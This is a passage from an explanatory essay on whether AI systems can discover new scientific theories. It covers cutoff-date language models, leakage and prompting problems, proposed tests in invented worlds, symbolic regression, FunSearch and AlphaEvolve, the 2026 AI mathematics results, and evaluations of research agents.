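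Modern material can also reach a model through conversation training. Levine and colleagues used one modern Claude model to rate talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. Hla's model learned from answers that modern language models had written freely, according to Luo and colleagues, who were much stricter with TypewriterLM. They accepted a training answer only if all its words, apart from common ones such as "the" and "this", came from a passage written before 1913.

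### Why failure proves little

If a cutoff model fails to discover relativity, the most likely reason is that it isn't very capable. Luo and colleagues gave these models difficult science questions from school tests. Most of the questions offer four answers, so guessing gets about 25% right. GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%.

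Some of this weakness comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote another set of questions, about everyday situations, in the prose of about 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. But most of it is due to the small amount of computation and text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so talkie needed about

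6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

which is 25,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Computation can increase, but people can't write any more text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT of 2022. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

The old text is also in poor condition. With the same computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions did only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

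*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that training a new model on old text doesn't show how a particular frontier model would have done. So the models capable enough to be interesting have already been trained on text about relativity, and the models that haven't are too weak for their failures to show much.

### Why success could mislead

Later text could leak into the training data, and one paragraph from an encyclopaedia could contain the whole idea. Prompts can also give the answer away. Even a fair description of light knocking electrons out of metal gives the model some help, because the person who chose that experiment already knows it was important. In 1900 it was one puzzle among hundreds, and part of Einstein's achievement was to see what it meant.

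The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model produces a sentence that sounds like relativity once in 100 answers, by chance. Someone who collects 100 answers has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Hla's examples are interesting, but to judge them we would have to know how often his model produced equally confident answers that were wrong.

A control could address both problems. The experimenter would write prompts that lead just as strongly toward ideas that failed, such as the idea that the Earth drags along the ether, the invisible substance that physicists of the time thought carried light waves. If the model accepts the false ideas about as often as the true ones, its remark about gravity and acceleration is worth little as evidence. If it resists the false ones and can give reasons, leading prompts are a much less plausible explanation for the remark.

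Tests can use recent science instead of old text, which is scarce. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to have read about. *Reconstruction* (2026) does something similar with ordinary research papers. A model gets the list of earlier works that a paper cites and has to propose the paper's main idea. Judges who don't know which system made the proposal then decide whether it matches the paper's idea. But the list is a strong hint, because someone who already had the idea chose the works on it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) controls what a model can look up, but describes what the model already learned in training as an unsolved problem.

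### A test that both sides could accept

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats rediscovering known laws as weak evidence of creativity. It recommends testing systems on unsolved problems and recording the question, the information available, the system's settings and every human contribution before anyone knows the result. But an unsolved problem may take decades to solve, or may have no solution. Tests in invented worlds give an answer within days, and keeping the same records would improve them.

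People would write the laws without help from AI and deposit them in a sealed file. Critics such as Zahavy would want at least some of the laws to depend on a quantity that no instrument displays. For example, a world might contain fifty beads that pull on one another, with the pull between beads i and j given by

F_ij = q_i × q_j

where q is a hidden property of each bead. Fifty beads make 1,225 pairs, and a predictor that treats each pair separately has to measure them all. An agent that thinks of q can measure the first bead against each of the others, add one more pair, and stop after 50 measurements. If the pulls among the first three beads are F₁₂ = 6, F₁₃ = 10 and F₂₃ = 15, then q₁² = 6 × 10 / 15 = 4. So q₁ = 2, q₂ = 3 and q₃ = 5. The other values follow from the remaining measurements, and the agent can then predict the 1,175 pairs that it hasn't tried.

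This q is still a lot like electric charge, so physicists should rate beforehand how far each world departs from textbook physics. The test should also make agents revise their theories. Halfway through, the agents could get an instrument that holds three beads at once, and find that the pull between two of them weakens when a third is close. They would then have to give up the assumption that the pull depends only on the pair.

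Agents should be scored on their predictions, and every run should count. Each agent would give probabilities for the results of new experiments, and a computer would compare these with what happens in the simulation. This would remove the need for a language model to judge whether a theory is right. An agent that added thirty wrong laws to its theory would lose points whenever those laws made its predictions worse.

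Human physicists who had never seen the worlds would take the same test, with the same instruments and the same number of experiments. Without this comparison, a system's failure would be hard to interpret, since the worlds might be too difficult. People who expect machines to build theories should be troubled if the physicists repeatedly found the hidden quantities and the best systems didn't. If the systems did as well as the physicists, even in the strangest worlds, Zahavy would have to explain what ability the systems still lacked.

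The leakage problem in cutoff models needs a separate experiment. Researchers could train several copies of the same model on text up to 1906, adding no later pages about relativity to the first, ten to the second, a thousand to the third, and so on. They would then give every copy the same physics problems and the same misleading prompts, and measure how many leaked pages it takes before a model of that size appears to discover relativity. If even a thousand pages made no difference, the model would be too weak for the test.

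## Whether machine discoveries so far amount to new theories

Tests with invented or withheld laws can show whether a machine can find a rule, but somebody already knows the rule. Since 2023 machines have also found things nobody knew. Most are answers to questions people had asked, so it isn't obvious that any of them is a theory.

### Three kinds of discovery

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

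- Category A is a new solution or capability, such as the transistor.
- Category B is a new equation or law. Their examples include Kepler's laws and the Standard Model of particle physics.
- Category C is a new mathematical framework or principle, such as calculus or general relativity.

The AI examples listed under A are protein folding and weather prediction. Those under B include a formula that estimates the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby cosmic structures. The entry under C is a question mark.

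But a theory doesn't need new mathematics. Category B contains both Kepler's laws, which describe orbits without explaining them, and the Standard Model, which explains a wide range of experiments. So a machine could build a theory without reaching Category C, and finding a new equation isn't enough to show that it has built one.

### From equations to predictors

Shalyt and colleagues also think that AI has gone through the stages of physics in reverse order. People first predicted patterns. Ancient astronomers knew, for example, that the Moon's phases return to the same dates after 19 years (235 lunar months last 6,939.69 days, and 19 years last 6,939.60). Much later, physicists found equations such as Kepler's, and then principles from which they could derive the equations. AI programs for physics started with equations and have moved towards prediction.

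One of the first was BACON, which Pat Langley introduced in 1977. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product, and it stopped when the result was constant. These are its steps for the planets, with the distance D from the Sun in Earth distances and the period P in years:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
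| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises as D/P falls. It then multiplies D/P by D²/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. BACON could find the law this easily only because somebody had given it a table with the right two variables.

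Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described in 2009, used evolution instead. It generated random formulas, altered and recombined their parts, and kept the formulas that fitted the data best. It found expressions for quantities that stay constant, such as energy, from recordings of swinging pendulums. AI Feynman followed in 2020. According to Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, it recovered all 100 equations in a test drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. The test supplied clean data and the relevant variables. Djajadikerta adds that such programs haven't shown they can find new equations. That seems a little harsh given the dark matter formula, but that formula gives a number without explaining it, much like Kepler's line for Mars.

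The most successful systems since then, including AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast, don't produce equations. Shalyt and colleagues say this reflects what people chose to build, not a law of AI's development, and that work on equations continues. They also admit their history is simplified. Maxwell, for example, reached his equations with the help of imaginary vortices that physicists later discarded. Some subjects may have no simple theory to find. If protein folding is one of them, accurate prediction may be the best anyone can do.

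The trend looks less clear now that language models do research, because they produce programs, formulas and proofs that people can at least read.

### Evolution with a language model

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is an evolutionary search in which a language model supplies the variation. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many n-digit lists of 0s, 1s and 2s as possible without including any three whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits there are nine lists, and the maximum is four. Nobody knows the maximum for more than six digits.

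With eight digits there are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists. The researchers wrote a program that repeatedly adds the list with the highest priority, provided it breaks no rule. They left only the function that sets the priorities to FunSearch, and started with one that treated every list alike. The search then went as follows:

1. Pick two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short programs.
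2. Show both to the language model, the worse one first, and have it write the next version.
3. Run the program with the new version and count the lists it chooses. Discard the version if it crashes or breaks a rule. Otherwise, store it with its score.
4. Repeat. The published results took about a million suggestions.

FunSearch runs several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck. Every four hours it empties the worse half of these populations and restarts each with a good program from one of the others.

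In 4 of 140 runs, FunSearch found a set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. The language model's parameters stayed fixed throughout. The model had learned from a vast amount of human code, so its suggestions were far from random, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it used little knowledge of the problem itself.

People contributed an idea partway through the work on a related problem, finding how fast the largest sets grow as n increases. FunSearch raised the best lower limit on this rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program and recognised a symmetry in how it treated certain groups of digits alike. When they restricted FunSearch to solutions with this symmetry, the limit rose to 2.2202.

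AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can rewrite programs of several hundred lines and needs thousands of suggestions from a language model instead of millions. The best-known result in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries in 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7² = 49. A matrix with about a million rows can be split into 4-by-4 blocks ten times over, and the new method then saves 1 − (48/49)¹⁰ ≈ 19% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's.

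Mathematicians have since built on that work. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations that works for any numbers one can halve, though without a measured gain in speed. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is about how the number of operations grows for very large matrices.

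*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. Usually it evolved programs that search for an answer within a time limit, so a single suggestion from the language model could lead to millions of trials that each needed little computation. The researchers also asked for programs that work for every size of a problem. Terence Tao, a co-author, got the idea for a new paper from one of these programs. Another produced a general construction, which a second AI system proved correct, and a third system turned that proof into one a computer could check.

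Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports help with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and better limits for two classic problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar method to find how many 1s fit in a grid without forming a forbidden block. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents conduct the search, designing and running experiments.

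These scores don't show where an improvement came from. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the system added were lines it had deleted earlier. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using 24 tests for each. Thirteen of the tuned programs equalled or beat the final result of the full run. Changes to a program's structure were more likely than most changes to raise the score, but the systems put more effort into adjusting numbers. The runs had only 100 steps each, so longer ones might behave differently.

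### What a score can't reward

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a computer can check answers quickly, the score shows how much better one answer is than another, and people can write most of the program beforehand. They excluded proving theorems because it's unclear how to score a partial proof.

A new theory is harder to score than a proof. Deutsch's objection about the missing judge applies here in a milder form, since a computer can count the lists in a cap set but can't easily tell whether a new concept is worth having. For example, William Farr mapped the deaths in London's 1849 cholera epidemic and found fewer deaths at greater heights above the Thames. He concluded that bad air collected in low places, but the low districts were also closest to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta points out that an AI trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next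 epidemic very well without forming the idea of a germ in the water, because nobody had recorded germs.

John Snow got further by collecting different records. In 1854 he found out which company supplied water to each of thousands of London houses. Houses supplied by one company had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000, and houses supplied by another had 37. Until he collected these records, no scoring method could have properly rewarded his idea. An agent that can collect new data could do the same, but only if it already suspected the water.

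Shalyt and colleagues suggest using contradictions as part of the score. A system would propose provisional principles, use algebra software to derive their consequences, and change the principles whenever the consequences conflicted with one another or with observations. This would suit a problem like Einstein's, which began with a conflict between two theories. However, false theories can also be consistent. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a positive sphere containing electrons was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but it was wrong.

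### Mathematics in 2026

Proofs turned out to be less of an obstacle than they had seemed in 2023. Shalyt and colleagues mention two results from 2026. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a function made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant (a measure of how much it stretches space) that is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function made of polynomials can undo it. One such function that sends two different inputs to the same output refutes the conjecture, and algebra software can check both the determinant and the outputs. At first nobody could see why Fable's example worked, but mathematicians have since explained it geometrically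 and generalised it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. If each group answers one problem, the release covers about one in eleven of the problems. It includes claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve even approximately in a reasonable time, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis implies that a certain function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2, and the weaker claim is that it has none with real part greater than 7/8.

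The checks on OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have only begun. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that affected two others, and reports that the company revised 14 more. These withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because many of the results haven't been fully checked. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half came out without full verification. The independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted haven't endorsed the results.

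Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which makes logical errors much less likely. Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about, because a valid proof of a slightly easier statement would also pass.

A correct proof can also be nearly useless to its readers. In 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts that a senior colleague looked up the OpenAI manuscript on a problem he cared about and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a reviewer. Some of the manuscripts may contain new concepts, but people will have to find them, as they found the symmetry in FunSearch's program.

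OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations is in a similar position. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether smooth flows always stay smooth. Mint reports that the model took 88 hours to produce its solution, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. 24tv.ua describes the result as a special case of the problem. It also reports that two mathematicians who had worked on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. In October, press reports still called it a proposed solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the problem, waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prize.

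### An enzyme and two rejected papers

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to tell how much a machine contributed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had chosen the subject and supplied much of the evidence before the model contributed anything. Dated records of what the group told Claude and what Claude proposed afterwards would help settle who had the idea.

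Other systems try to do the whole job of a scientist, from reading the literature to writing the paper. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist to a workshop at a machine learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers. However, reviewers' scores may not reliably identify new theories. Djajadikerta argues that systems which judge ideas by simulated peer review will favour those that look plausible within the existing framework.

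Kirgis and colleagues used stricter judges in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers who already have their own answer may judge others harshly. The failure is still informative because the agents could evidently do the technical work.

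The table sorts these results by category and by who did which part:

| Result | Category | Who chose the question | Where the concepts came from | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter formula | B | People | Variables chosen by people | Fit to data |
| FunSearch's cap set | A | People | Existing mathematics and code | A scoring program |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | A | People | Existing mathematics and code | Exact calculation |
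| Jacobian counterexample | A | People | Unclear at first | Algebra |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mostly A | People | Not yet clear | Lean for many, and mathematicians |
| Anthropic's enzyme | A | Disputed | Disputed | Not yet clear |
| Work tested by Kirgis and colleagues | None accepted | People | Agents chose the approach | The original researchers |

In every case where the record shows who chose the question, people did. A machine could still build a theory to answer a question people chose, just as Einstein explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that physicists had known about for decades. But nothing in the table is clearly a case of a machine proposing an explanation of what produces a set of observations, then testing and revising it.

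### Does the empty category matter?

In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf writes that he was an excellent student because he could predict exam questions, but then found he was a mediocre researcher because he couldn't challenge what he had learned. He thinks language models are excellent students of this kind. In a 2016 game of Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a brilliant 37th move that no expert expected. Wolf considers even that move an answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and thinks the real equivalent of Einstein's work would have been to invent the game.

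In 2025, Wolf wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, which is hard to maintain after the proof about unit distances. But he also expected AI to produce elegant proofs soon and said they wouldn't count, so OpenAI's manuscripts don't refute his main objection, even if they are all correct.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that Category C discoveries are lacking because new ideas are easy to produce but it is hard to judge which are worth years of work. Good physicists do this by instinct and rarely write down how, so models have had little to learn it from. Training that favours the most plausible answer also makes a model less likely to stick with an unpopular one. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, a program from the 1970s, had a different limitation. It combined simple ideas, kept the ones it rated as interesting, and reportedly rediscovered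 prime numbers, but Djajadikerta writes that many of its concepts were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

The obvious reply is that almost no human scientist produces a new framework either. Wolf himself puts the number of paradigm shifts at one or two a year. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, so at two a year there is one for every 4.5 million years of research. Suppose that AI systems have already done as much as a million human researchers do in a year. At the human rate, the expected number of new frameworks would be only about 0.22, and the chance of seeing none would be

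e^(−0.22) ≈ 80%

This treats all researchers as interchangeable and assumes that machines are free to choose their subjects, which they mostly aren't. But it shows that the lack of a machine-made framework after a few years is weak evidence of a permanent barrier. The evidence will be stronger if machines keep solving famous problems for another decade without producing one.

The categories also depend on hindsight. Shalyt and colleagues place Max Planck's 1900 formula for the light from hot objects among equations that fit data without explaining them, but within a few decades it had led to quantum theory. They acknowledge that the Schwarzschild metric is a similar case, since it is only one solution of Einstein's equations but led physicists to black holes. Camps-Valls and colleagues quote Kuhn's remark that a scientific community needs time to recognise "both that something is and what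 it is". If a machine produced the equivalent of Planck's formula this year, people would probably put it in category B.

People and machines can also contribute to a new framework together. Shalyt and colleagues' example of Category C from mathematics is the theory of conservative matrix fields, which unifies many formulas for constants such as π. Algorithms had generated a large number of new formulas, which helped researchers find the theory.

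### What discovery would count

High-temperature superconductors would make a good test. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first of a family of copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at surprisingly high temperatures, and physicists still don't agree on why. If an AI system screened millions of compounds and found one that did this at room temperature, the discovery would deserve a Nobel Prize, but it would be a Category A discovery. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, has already predicted 2.2 million new crystals, mostly by swapping elements within known structures.

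Suppose instead that the system found that two groups of these compounds respond differently to pressure, and proposed that an unmeasured property was responsible. It would have to specify how to measure this property and predict which untested compounds would lose their superconductivity when the property changed. If laboratories confirmed most of the predictions, and the system revised its explanation to account for the failures, it would have built a theory, even without new mathematics.

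Outsiders would still need a complete record to see how much of the theory came from people. According to International Business Times, OpenAI published the number of problems its model attempted and summaries of some of its reasoning, but not the prompts.
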